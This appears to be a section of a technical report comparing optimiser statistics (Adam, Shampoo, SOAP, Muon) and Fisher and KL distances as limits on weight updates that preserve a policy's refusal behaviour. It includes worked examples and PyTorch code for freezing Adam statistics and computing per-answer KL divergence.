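Suppose v is 10⁻⁸ for one weight and 10⁻¹² for another. One update changes the first weight by 0.001, and another changes the second weight by 0.02. Weighting squared changes by √v gives the second update four times the squared size of the first, whereas weighting them by v gives the first update 25 times the squared size of the second.

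The merging method in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) ranks parameter changes by v times the squared change, but weights the models by √v when averaging them.

Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?*, explain that the root makes the step independent of the scale of the loss. If a developer sums the loss over 64 examples instead of averaging it, every gradient grows by a factor of 64 and v by a factor of 4,096. Adam's step stays the same, but dividing by v without the root would shrink the step by a factor of 64.

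Neither version of the distance has this protection. The same switch multiplies the squared size of a given update by 64 with √v and by 4,096 with v, so a numerical limit is meaningless unless the developer also records how the loss was scaled. With √v, the metric also loses the invariance to rescaled neurons that it has with v.

Lin and colleagues found that training without the square root matched the usual version on vision transformers and did better on convolutional networks. The square root helped under the older practice of a constant learning rate. These results concern training and don't show which version better predicts a change in behaviour.

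Knowing the optimiser doesn't tell us which metric to use either. With both running averages switched off, Adam's step is in the direction of steepest descent under both the √v metric and the measure mentioned earlier for AdamW, the largest change to any single weight.

There is a little direct evidence on how far Adam's steps depart from natural-gradient steps. In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Paka-Hegde (2026) measured √(ΔᵀFΔ) / |Δᵀg| for each step Δ on four small problems, the largest of which was a network with about 700 weights. The measure rose to about 1,000 on that network, which Paka-Hegde interprets as severe misalignment. But the measure's minimum, 1/√(gᵀF⁻¹g), grows as the gradient shrinks, so some of the rise may come from training going well.

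### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Adam's v sets a separate penalty for changing each weight and does not account for how changes to different weights interact. Storing a penalty for every pair of weights in a 4096 by 4096 layer would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers.

Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, approximates that table with two 4096 by 4096 matrices, L and R. L is a running average of ggᵀ and R is a running average of gᵀg, where g is the layer's gradient arranged as a matrix. The step is −ηL⁻ᵖgR⁻ᵖ, so the squared size of a change ΔW is the trace of ΔWᵀLᵖΔWRᵖ. According to *How Bregman Divergences Shape Shampoo* (2026), the original version used p = 1/4 and modern versions use p = 1/2.

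Choosing the power p raises the same problem as choosing between √v and v. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (Morwani, Shapira and Vyas, 2024) finds that the square of Shampoo's original approximation is close to the best two-factor approximation of the average squared gradient. A Fisher-like distance therefore needs p = 1. If the average squared gradients along two directions differ by a factor of 10,000, and the two-factor form is exact, then the squared distances for equal-sized steps along them differ by a factor of 10,000 for p = 1, 100 for p = 1/2 and 10 for p = 1/4.

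SOAP (Vyas, Morwani et al., 2024), an optimiser derived from Shampoo, rotates the gradient into the eigenbases of L and R and runs Adam there. Under SOAP's metric, the squared size of an update is the sum of its squared changes in the rotated coordinates, each multiplied by that coordinate's √v. The rotations change slowly during training, so measuring an update this way requires the rotations and v from the same moment.

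The metric also depends on implementation details. The recipe in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) splits each matrix into blocks of at most 512 coordinates per side and leaves sides longer than 10,000 unrotated. Reordering hidden units can move them into different blocks, so a SOAP distance computed with this recipe can fail a permutation-symmetry test that an Adam distance passes.

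Muon keeps no average of squared gradients. It takes the momentum matrix, sets all its nonzero singular values to one and multiplies the result by η. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) points out that every ideal Muon step on a matrix therefore has a spectral norm of η. The total movement, measured by the Frobenius norm, can still reach 64η in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which is why *Mousse* (2026) describes the spectral norm as the looser constraint.

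| Optimiser | Statistics it keeps | Changes to one matrix that count as equally large |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | v, with one entry per weight | Equal sum of squared changes, each multiplied by √v |
| Shampoo | L and R | Equal trace of ΔWᵀLᵖΔWRᵖ |
| SOAP | L, R, their eigenvectors, and v in rotated coordinates | Equal sum of squared rotated changes, each multiplied by √v |
| Muon | Momentum only | Equal spectral norm |

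Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, show that Shampoo with p = 1/4 and no running averages takes the same kind of step as Muon, one whose singular values are all equal. They motivate the spectral norm by showing that, for a single linear layer under squared loss, the loss after a weight change is at most its linear approximation plus a term proportional to the squared spectral norm of the change.

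*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns against grouping Shampoo, SOAP and Muon together as second-order methods. Shampoo and SOAP use the history of gradients, whereas Muon normalises the current momentum. A developer therefore has no gradient statistics to reuse for matrices trained with Muon. The distance that matches Muon is the spectral norm of the weight change.

The spectral description is also idealised. Muon's fast approximation leaves very small singular values below their target, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that random or inverted singular values work just as well in training, so Muon's success is weak evidence that the spectral norm measures the changes that matter.

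### How v differs from the Fisher diagonal

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, examined whether v can replace the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The two differ in four ways, illustrated here by a policy that refuses each prompt with probability 0.9. Suppose one weight shifts the refusal logit equally on all prompts. The slope of the log-probability is then 0.1 when the policy refuses and −0.9 when it complies, so the Fisher entry for that weight is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

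Adam computes its squared slopes from the answers in the training data, while the Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the policy. If every recorded answer is a refusal, the average squared slope is 0.1² = 0.01, one ninth of the Fisher value of 0.09. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) argued that optimisers should use the true Fisher diagonal, partly for this reason.

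Adam averages the gradients in a batch and then squares the average, so opposite gradients cancel. Suppose a batch has nine refusals, each with a gradient of 0.1, and one compliant answer with a gradient of −0.9. The gradients sum to 9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, so the squared average is zero, while the average of the squares is 0.09.

Over many random batches of size B with 90% refusals, the squared average gradient comes to 0.09/B, so multiplying v by B recovers 0.09. This correction works only if the gradients average out to about zero. If all the recorded answers are refusals, every batch has an average gradient of 0.1, and v is 0.01 whatever the batch size. With B = 64, the correction then gives 0.64 instead of 0.01. In general, the expected squared average is μ² + σ²/B, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the per-example gradient, so multiplying by B recovers σ² but also multiplies μ²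 by B.

When answers are sampled from the policy, μ is always 0, and Lin and colleagues prove that the batch estimate is unbiased in that case. With recorded answers, μ approaches zero only near the end of training, so Mahdavinia and colleagues assume that the model is close to a minimum and that its probabilities match the data.

The average v includes stale gradients, computed at earlier weights. A decay of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 steps, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Li and colleagues state a memory of about 10,000 steps, but that would need a decay of 0.9999. With 0.95, a common choice for language models, the memory is about 20 steps.

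### Six tests of the substitution

Li and colleagues replaced the Fisher diagonal with v in six existing methods. Their "Fisher" uses recorded labels, so the experiments test the last three differences but not the first.

| Use | Score | Fisher | v | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5-Large models | Average accuracy | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
| Merging RoBERTa models by gradient matching | Average accuracy | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain averaging) |
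| Removing 75% of an image classifier's weights | Accuracy | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| Choosing which fine-tuned BERT weights to keep | Average test score | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
| Choosing a helpful extra training task, from ten of the same type | Average of 1/rank of the best task | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 (dataset size) |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), split CIFAR-100 | Accuracy over all tasks | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no penalty) |

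The scores for v are close to the Fisher scores in most rows, and neither version is consistently better. When the extra task could come from any of the 21 candidate datasets, the Fisher version ranked the best one higher (0.312 against 0.261). According to the paper's text, v is slightly ahead in all three EWC experiments, but the reported results put it slightly behind in each. It scored 98.59 against 99.59 on split MNIST and 94.47 against 94.55 on permuted MNIST, and the CIFAR-100 result is in the table.

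EWC is the closest of the six to a safe-update method, because it penalises distance from old weights. It is also the only one in which the scale of v matters, since the others depend only on relative values. Without rescaling, v gave 61.53% accuracy on CIFAR-100, no better than using no penalty. Li and colleagues fixed this by multiplying v by the number of examples used in the original Fisher estimate. They have no formal justification for that factor and recommend searching over nearby values.

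The weakest result came from a harder version of permuted MNIST, in which the network had to tell apart the classes from all tasks at once. Accuracy was 48.25 with the Fisher penalty, 46.73 with no penalty and 29.64 with v. EWC is known to perform poorly in this setting, but with v it did considerably worse than no penalty.

Short training also made v a worse metric. When the researchers merged each T5 model's best checkpoint instead of its final one, the Fisher average rose to 59.0 and the v average fell to 55.1. They suspect that v had not accumulated enough steps. Lowering the decay to 0.95 reduced the CIFAR-100 score to 72.80, whereas squaring a summed gradient at the final weights, with no running average, gave 75.38. In that experiment, the missing scale factor lowered the score far more than squaring after averaging did.

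None of this shows that v is better than Euclidean distance for limiting an update. The EWC baseline is described in one place as training with no penalty and in another as replacing the Fisher matrix with the identity matrix. Only the second would be a Euclidean comparison.

Mahdavinia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on mathematics, coding, knowledge recall and two kinds of instruction following. For some of the models, they kept only the highest-ranked weight changes and reset the other weights to their base-model values. When they kept 1–5% of the changes, ranking them by v times the squared change gave instruction-following scores 0.10 to 0.16 higher than ranking them by size alone.

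The two rankings also favoured different layers. With 40% of all changes kept, the v ranking kept about 1% of the changes to the first layer's query and key weights, while the size ranking kept about 30%. For the fifth layer's value weights, the figures were 82% and 42%. A Euclidean distance would therefore emphasise query and key changes that contributed little to the new skill.

Using √v to average the five models was less successful, scoring 0.536 by itself against 0.551 for plain averaging. Selecting changes by v and then averaging plainly scored 0.560, while selecting by v and averaging with √v scored 0.582. The same experiments also tested a compressed version of v for developers who find the full version too large to store. It keeps only row and column totals, which reduces 16.8 million numbers to 8,192 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and it scored 0.571.

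### When the training objective isn't safety

All these experiments measured skills, and v came from training on those same skills. Suppose a weight affects only refusals and a developer takes v from a run on mathematics. The weight's gradients in that run are close to zero, so its entry in v is too, and changing the weight barely increases the distance even though it could remove the refusals. This is a realistic concern because Springer and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can start out almost perpendicular to safety-relevant directions.

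Mahdavinia and colleagues found that v was very similar across their five models. This may not justify using v from one task in place of v from another, because the similarity holds for most weights, while safety may depend on a small minority, and none of the five tasks was refusal. A direct check would compare v with squared gradients on refusal prompts, especially for the weights where the refusal gradients are largest.

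In reinforcement learning, the optimiser's squared-gradient statistics also depend on the reward. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by its advantage, which is how much better than expected the action turned out. The squared gradient therefore contains the squared advantage, a factor that the Fisher matrix doesn't have. If two actions have advantages of 2 and 0.1 and their log-probability gradients are the same size, the first contributes 400 times as much to the average squared gradient.

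This metric can stop protecting refusals when the policy already refuses reliably. Some methods compute the advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt. If the policy refuses every time and each refusal earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to v. For a weight that matters only on such prompts, v shrinks by 0.1% per step and falls below 1% of its old value after 5,000 steps. Changes to that weight would then add very little to the distance. Other terms in the loss, such as a KL penalty, also contribute to v, so what it measures depends on the whole training recipe.

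The optimiser's statistics may also be unavailable. Li and colleagues note that developers do not commonly share optimiser state. An outside auditor with a released model usually has only the weights. Even the original developer may have trained with adapters, in which case v describes the two adapter factors instead of the full matrix they modify.

The saving in computation is also limited. In the six tests, computing the Fisher diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, while loading v took less than a second. Eight T5-Large models took about eight hours in total. If the reference policy and some safety prompts are available, that is a modest amount of computation for statistics about the right behaviour.

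### Freezing the statistics

During retraining, Adam keeps updating v with gradients from the new task, so a limit computed with the current v changes too. Suppose v for some weight falls by a factor of 100 as the new task's loss goes down. The permitted change in that weight then grows by a factor of 3.2 if the metric uses √v, or 10 if it uses v. If the new loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and the measured distance can shrink towards zero however far the policy has moved.

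The remedy is to keep two copies. The optimiser updates one as usual, and the developer freezes the other for measuring distance:

1. Freeze v when the reference policy is approved, before any training on the new task. If v comes from the reference policy's own training run, use a point after several thousand steps with a low learning rate.
2. If suitable prompts are available, collect fresh statistics instead. Set the learning rate to zero and run about 3,000 steps with β₂ = 0.999, after which older gradients make up only 5% of v. The weights stay fixed, so no gradient is stale. Using answers drawn from the policy, with their negative log-probability as the loss, also removes the problem of recorded labels.
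3. Correct v for its starting value of zero, and multiply it by the batch size if the distance uses v itself and the loss is a batch average.
4. Save the result with the reference weights, the loss scaling, the batch size and a description of the data.
5. Replace the frozen copy only when developers approve a new reference policy. The old numerical limit does not carry over to the new statistics.

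The following functions freeze v from a PyTorch Adam or AdamW optimiser and compute both squared sizes:

```python
def freeze(model, optimiser, beta2=0.999):
    saved = {}
    for name, p in model.named_parameters():
        s = optimiser.state[p]
        v = s["exp_avg_sq"].double() / (1 - beta2 ** float(s["step"]))
        saved[name] = (p.detach().double().clone(), v)
    return saved

def squared_sizes(model, saved, batch_size):
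    root = fisher_like = 0.0
    for name, p in model.named_parameters():
        reference, v = saved[name]
        u2 = (p.detach().double() - reference) ** 2
        root += (v.sqrt() * u2).sum().item()
        fisher_like += (batch_size * v * u2).sum().item()
    return root, fisher_like
```

The first function stops with an error if a weight has no statistics, for example because its layer did not train. Skipping such weights would let them move without adding to the distance. Weights with a v of zero also add nothing to the distance but don't trigger an error, so a developer should count them and give them a minimum coefficient before relying on the result.

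## Fisher distance and where it misleads

Adam's statistics reflect the training objective, so they can miss behaviour that the objective doesn't involve. Fisher distance doesn't depend on a reward or loss. It measures how much an update changes the policy's probabilities on a chosen set of states. It is accurate for very small updates, regardless of how the software stores the weights, but for larger updates it can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. For a policy that refuses reliably, this error makes dangerous updates look small.

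### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Take a single state, and let g be the gradient of log π(a | s) and H its matrix of second derivatives, both at the reference weights. The KL divergence from the reference policy to the updated one is the average fall in log-probability over actions drawn from the reference policy. A small update u changes the log-probability of an action by about uᵀg + ½uᵀHu, so

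KL ≈ −uᵀE[g] − ½uᵀE[H]u.

The term with E[g] is zero. Multiplying g by the action's probability gives the gradient of that probability, and these gradients cancel when added over all actions, because the probabilities always add up to one. For the other term, differentiating log π twice gives H = ∇²π/π − ggᵀ. The average of ∇²π/π is zero for the same reason, which leaves E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. The average of ggᵀ over actions and states is the Fisher matrix F, so

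KL ≈ ½uᵀFu.

The error is third order in u. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* adds that the KL divergence in the opposite direction has the same second-order term, so the direction matters only for larger updates.

The formula can be checked on the two-weight policy, which takes action 1 with probability sigmoid(w₂ · relu(w₁)). For an increase of 0.1 in the second weight at (1, 1), the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.00098, and the true value is 0.00097. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports a larger check on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights, using deliberately small changes to their activations instead of their weights. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with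 a median ratio of 1.000.

The squared Fisher distance also equals E[(uᵀg)²], the average squared first-order change in log-probability. Smooth reparametrisation leaves it unchanged because the log-probability of an action starts to change at the same rate whether the software stores a weight or its logarithm. For finite updates the invariance is only approximate, as with any transformed metric, unless the change of coordinates is affine (a linear map plus a shift).

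By Chentsov's theorem, on which Picozzi builds, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that is unchanged by transformations that preserve statistical information. Suppose someone splits the action "refuse" into polite and curt refusals, always in the ratio 70 to 30. The split adds no information about the policy, so the Fisher distance stays the same. The sum of squared probability changes would fall, because the split multiplies the refusal term by 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

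For a network that outputs logits, F is the average of JᵀF_R J, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights and F_R is the Fisher matrix of the probabilities with respect to the logits. The quadratic formula therefore makes two approximations, either of which can fail while the other holds. It replaces the true change in the logits with the linear prediction Ju, and it then treats the KL divergence as a quadratic function of the logits.

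### Natural gradient and trust regions

Amari's natural gradient step (1998), −ηF⁻¹g, is the steepest step under Fisher distance, where g is now the gradient of the loss. Amari computed F exactly for a perceptron (a network without hidden layers) with normally distributed inputs, but larger networks need approximations.

Kakade's natural policy gradient (2001) brought the method to reinforcement learning to make learning faster. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that ordinary policy gradients can be extremely slow because they almost vanish for actions that the policy rarely takes. In a policy with two actions, refuse and comply, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the refusal logit contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the refusal probability p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. F contains the same factor, so it cancels in F⁻¹g,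 and the logit moves equally fast at both probabilities. This helps a policy unlearn bad behaviour, but it also makes good behaviour easier to lose, since a new reward for compliance lowers the refusal logit as quickly when p is 0.999 as when it is 0.5.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, turned the distance into a limit. With g now the gradient of the expected reward, the update that maximises gᵀu subject to ½uᵀFu ≤ ε is

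u = √(2ε / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g.

TRPO finds F⁻¹g by conjugate gradients, which never form F explicitly, and then searches along that direction for an acceptable step.

*PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry* (Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) explains that TRPO's theory and practice use different distances. The theory guarantees that the expected reward improves by at least a predicted gain minus a penalty. The penalty is 4γR/(1 − γ)³ times the largest KL divergence in any state, where R is the largest reward and γ discounts each later step. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor is about four million, so a largest divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 40,000, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Practical TRPO instead limits the average divergence over states, because the maximum is too hard to compute, and users choose the limit by experiment. Even the theoretical guarantee covers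 only reward, so it does not protect behaviour that the reward leaves out.

Lascu and colleagues replace the maximum in the theory with an average over visited states. Their bound uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. They use this bound to derive a version of PPO with a smooth penalty. This version performed about as well as ordinary PPO on standard tasks, and they don't claim it is better.

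Other recent work applies the same geometry to new settings. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) uses it for policies that build objects step by step, and claims invariance only for identifiable coordinates, where different values give different policies. A large network's weights are not identifiable. *ENIGMA* (2025) adds a penalty on a language model's hidden states, to catch drift that is small in KL divergence but large in those states. Such a penalty makes the distance depend on coordinates again, because a network can compute the same outputs from differently scaled hidden states.

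### Zero-cost directions

At the weights (1, 1), the logit of the two-weight policy has a slope of 1 in each weight. The update (t, −t) therefore leaves the logit unchanged to first order, and its Fisher distance is zero for every t. The true logit is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². At t = 0.1, the KL divergence is only 0.00001, so the error in the Fisher distance hardly matters. At t = 2, the weights are (3, −1), the probability of action 1 has fallen from 0.731 to 0.047, and the true KL divergence is 1.66.

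The error here comes from the linear prediction of the logit. With the true logit change of −4, the quadratic formula gives 1.57, which is nearly right.

The direction (1, −1) has zero Fisher length because it is tangent to the curve w₁w₂ = 1 of equivalent weights. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes such directions as having zero first-order statistical distinguishability. A long straight step along one can still change the policy.

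Estimating F from a small sample of states creates more directions with zero Fisher distance. With two actions, each state adds at most one to the rank of F. If a developer estimates F for a million-weight policy from 1,000 states, at least 999,000 independent directions have zero Fisher distance, and many of them may change the policy in states outside the sample.

A Fisher matrix F that assigns zero distance to steps in some directions is singular, so it has no inverse and F⁻¹g is undefined. *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that natural gradients and the other main tools of information geometry require a non-singular metric. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that the Fisher matrix of an overparametrised network is not a valid Riemannian metric. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces F with F + λI. *LOCU* (2026), a method for policies with several constraints, suggests damping to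 make the matrix invertible.

Damping makes the distance nonzero in every direction, but the result depends heavily on λ. Suppose the limit on half the squared distance is 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the update (t, −t) can go as far as t = 1, where the weights are (2, 0), the probability is 0.5 and the true KL divergence is 0.11, eleven times the limit. With λ = 0.1, it must stop at t = 0.32, where the KL divergence is 0.001. For half the squared distance to match the true KL divergence of the move to (3, −1), λ would have to be 0.415. This is larger than F's only nonzero eigenvalue, 0.393, so the distance would be mostly Euclidean.

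However, damping makes the distance depend on how the policy is parameterised. The weights (10, 0.1) define the same policy as (1, 1), and the equivalent of the update (t, −t) is (10t, −0.1t). With λ = 0.1, the same limit allows t to reach only 0.045 from (10, 0.1), compared with 0.32 from (1, 1). Picozzi measured a similar effect on activations. Transforming the damping matrix along with the coordinates reproduced the original natural-gradient step to within 10⁻¹², while resetting the matrix to the identity changed the step substantially.

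A developer can keep part of the invariance by adding λ times the diagonal of F instead of λI. In the example, this makes the update's distance identical at both sets of weights. This damping is still not invariant to symmetries that mix coordinates, and it adds nothing for a weight whose diagonal Fisher entry is zero. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* treats damping mainly as a way to keep steps within the region where the quadratic formula is reliable. That region changes during training, so no single λ suits a whole run.

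### Confident policies

Suppose an update lowers the probability of refusing a dangerous request from 0.999 to 0.5. The refusal logit falls from 6.9 to 0, and the quadratic Fisher approximation to the KL divergence is ½ × 0.999 × 0.001 × 6.9² ≈ 0.024. The true KL divergence is 0.685, about 29 times as large.

This time the logit change is exact, and the error comes from the quadratic approximation. As the logit falls, the refusal probability drops by only about 0.001 per unit near 0.999, but by 0.25 per unit at 0.5. Extrapolating the initial rate over 6.9 units therefore gives a probability of 0.992 instead of the correct 0.5. A limit of 0.01 on the quadratic approximation allows the logit to fall by 4.5. This lowers the refusal probability to 0.919, so the rate of compliance rises from 0.1% to 8.1%, and the true KL divergence is 0.079.

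The error depends on the choice of coordinates. *AEM* (2026) writes the Fisher metric in terms of probabilities, where the quadratic estimate is half the sum of (change in probability)² / (old probability). For the fall from 0.999 to 0.5, this comes to 125. Both 0.024 and 125 come from the same metric at the same reference policy and describe the same change in behaviour. The two formulas agree only for tiny changes.

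This also resolves an apparent contradiction with *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), which finds that a fixed change in an action's probability causes the largest KL divergence when the probability is near 0 or 1. A fixed change in the logit causes the smallest divergence there. Weights affect probabilities through the logits, so a weight change to a confident policy appears small when measured by KL divergence. The paper skips training samples with extreme probabilities, which kept training stable where the standard method without importance ratios collapsed. However, skipping a refusal sample doesn't protect the refusal from training on other prompts, which changes the same weights.

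Another remedy is to recompute F after every small step and add up the distances. From 0.999 to 0.5 the total is 1.51, and half its square is 1.14, much closer to the true KL divergence than 0.024. But this requires a new estimate of F at each step, and the total includes movement that later steps reverse.

One can also check whether an update is small enough for a quadratic formula to be accurate. Let δ be the change in an action's log-probability. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) bounds the ratio of the KL divergence to the average of δ², in terms of the largest |δ| over all actions. If no |δ| exceeds 0.1, so no probability changes by more than about 10% of its old value, the ratio lies between 0.484 and 0.517, close to the ½ that the quadratic formula assumes. In the refusal example, the ratio is 1.3. The condition is strict for a language model because it covers every token in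 the vocabulary, including those with negligible probability.

### Rare states

If the probability of refusal falls from 0.999 to 0.5 on the one prompt in 10,000 that is dangerous, and nothing else changes, the average KL divergence is about 0.00007, so a limit on the average allows the change, as in the earlier trust-region example. In a deployment with a billion prompts a day, 100,000 would be dangerous, and the number of compliant answers to them would rise from about 100 to 50,000 a day.

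The Fisher matrix has the same weakness because it is an average over the same states. The choice of states determines which behaviour the distance protects, and probably matters more for safety than the choice between Fisher distance and KL divergence.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training can affect mainly the opening tokens of an answer. If the KL divergence is 0.685 at the first of 100 tokens and zero afterwards, the average per token is about 0.007. Summing the divergences over the whole answer avoids this.

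One remedy is to average over dangerous prompts instead of ordinary traffic, which raises the figure from 0.00007 back to 0.685. Another is to add a separate barrier term for those prompts. Either way, the measurement covers only the conditions in the sample. When Latif and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the weights were unchanged. We can therefore infer little about a deployment with reasoning on from a distance measured with reasoning off.

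System prompts raise the same issue. Latif and colleagues train with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests, and then remove it for testing because users of an open model may not include it. A KL limit computed with such a prompt would not limit changes in the model's behaviour without it.

TRPO's theory uses the largest divergence instead of the average, and we can compute this maximum over a finite sample of prompts. But it covers only the prompts in the sample, and a small random sample of ordinary traffic will usually miss the rare dangerous ones.

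### Small divergence, large probability ratios

Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous answer with probability one in a million, and an update makes it 1,000 times more likely, raising the probability to one in a thousand. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.001, because that answer has little weight in an average over the reference policy's actions.

*Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem for training stability. Methods such as PPO reuse actions sampled from an older policy and weight each one by its probability ratio, so one action with a ratio of 1,000 can dominate a batch. For safety, the ratio matters even without reuse, because the update makes the dangerous answer a thousand times as common.

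Trivedi and colleagues propose measuring the two policies' overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ√(pq). For small updates it is 1 − ⅛uᵀFu, so it agrees with Fisher distance up to a constant. Their version of PPO clips the square root of the probability ratio, and another method penalises that square root's deviation from one. They tested both on six simulated robot tasks with nine random seeds each and report better overall performance than PPO and TRPO. Better performance is weak evidence that the methods control large ratios more tightly. On the Humanoid task, PPO's 99th-percentile ratio shrank during training, while the new method kept a larger upper tail and continued to learn.

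The table compares several measures on the two examples. The Fisher–Rao row uses the definition by Lascu and colleagues, 4Σ(√p − √q)², which equals 8(1 − overlap).

| Measure | Refusal falls from 0.999 to 0.5 | Dangerous answer rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula in logits, at the reference policy | 0.024 | 0.00002 |
| Quadratic formula in logits, at the new policy | 6.0 | 0.024 |
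| KL divergence, reference to new | 0.685 | 0.0010 |
| KL divergence, new to reference | 2.76 | 0.0059 |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 1.08 | 0.0019 |
| Half the variance of the probability ratio | 125 | 0.50 |

The overlap measure gives the rare answer only about twice as much weight as the KL divergence does. Reversing the KL divergence helps more, because it then averages over the new policy's actions. The variance of the ratio is the most sensitive, and *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it as a penalty. This still permits large individual ratios, but the penalty grows with the square of the deviation.

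Estimating that variance from sampled answers can give a value that is far too low. The reference policy gives the dangerous answer once in a million attempts, so a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimated variance will be about 0.000001 instead of 1. Sampling is avoidable for a single token, because a language model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary, but there are far too many possible complete answers to list.

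Capping each probability ratio seems more direct. With PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the one-in-a-million answer's probability once it reaches 1.2 in a million. Clipping doesn't enforce this range, though, and Lascu and colleagues cite experiments in which ratios left it. *BandPO* (2026) argues that the fixed cap prevents a policy from exploring rare but rewarding actions, and replaces it with bounds that depend on each action's probability. This improved performance in tests on models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. But a safety limit is meant to keep rare, harmful actions rare, and a bound derived from a KL limit of 0.001 would let the one-in-a-million answer become about a thousand times as likely.

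### Temperature and injected noise

Sampling temperature T divides the logits before the policy turns them into probabilities. Changing T rescales the Fisher metric without changing the network. For a policy with two actions, the logit's entry in the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)/T², where p is the probability of one of the actions at that temperature.

| Temperature | Fisher entry at logit 1 | Fisher entry at logit 6.9 |
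|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.000004 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.0074 |

Lowering the temperature increases the Fisher distance for changes to the uncertain policy and reduces it almost to zero for changes to the confident one. At T = 0.5, the quadratic formula gives 0.0001 for the update that moves the refusal logit from 6.9 to 0, while the true KL divergence is 0.693. If the policy always takes its most probable action, small changes usually have no effect, but the action switches when one logit overtakes another.

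Temperature also affects behaviour directly. Latif and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.3 for a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model without changing the weights, so every weight distance was zero, but the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.4% to 8.3% on one test set and from 6.0% to 14.1% on another.

For policies with continuous actions, injected noise has a similar effect. If a robot's action is the network's output plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, shifting the output by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.1²/(2σ²). This is 0.5 for σ = 0.1 and 0.005 for σ = 1. If the robot runs without noise after training, the shift changes its action by 0.1 in both cases.

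*Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in image and video generators that turn noise into a picture in a few steps. These generators add fresh noise at each step during training but not when deployed. The paper shows that the KL divergence is ½G² times the squared change in the network's output, where G depends on how much of the noise is fresh. For a step from noise level 0.75 to 0.5, the formula gives G² = 0.56 if all the noise is fresh, 0.50 for the best mixture, and 1.45 if the fresh noise has a standard deviation of only 0.22. The same change in output can therefore give a KL divergence almost three times as large.

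Developers should measure the distance at the temperature and noise level used in deployment, and record both with the distance limit. If the deployed policies are deterministic, the KL divergence is either zero or infinite, so it is more informative to compare the chosen actions or the gaps between the highest logits.

### Measuring KL divergence directly

Once an update exists, computing its true KL divergence removes the errors from both approximations. It gives 1.66 for the move to (3, −1) and 0.685 for the lost refusals. For a language model, a developer samples answers from the reference policy, runs both models on the same text and compares their probabilities at every token:

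```python
import torch

def kl_per_answer(ref_logits, new_logits, mask, temperature=1.0):
    p = torch.log_softmax(ref_logits.double() / temperature, dim=-1)
    q = torch.log_softmax(new_logits.double() / temperature, dim=-1)
    per_token = (p.exp() * (p - q)).sum(dim=-1)
    return (per_token * mask).sum(dim=-1)
```

The mask is 1 at positions whose next token belongs to the answer and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the results over many sampled answers to a prompt estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. Keeping a separate figure for each prompt shows on which prompts the policy changed, which an overall average would not show.

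If the new policy begins to comply, a comparison on reference answers doesn't cover what it writes next, because the reference policy almost never produces such text. Sampling from the new policy and measuring the divergence in the opposite direction covers this case, so both measurements are worth making.

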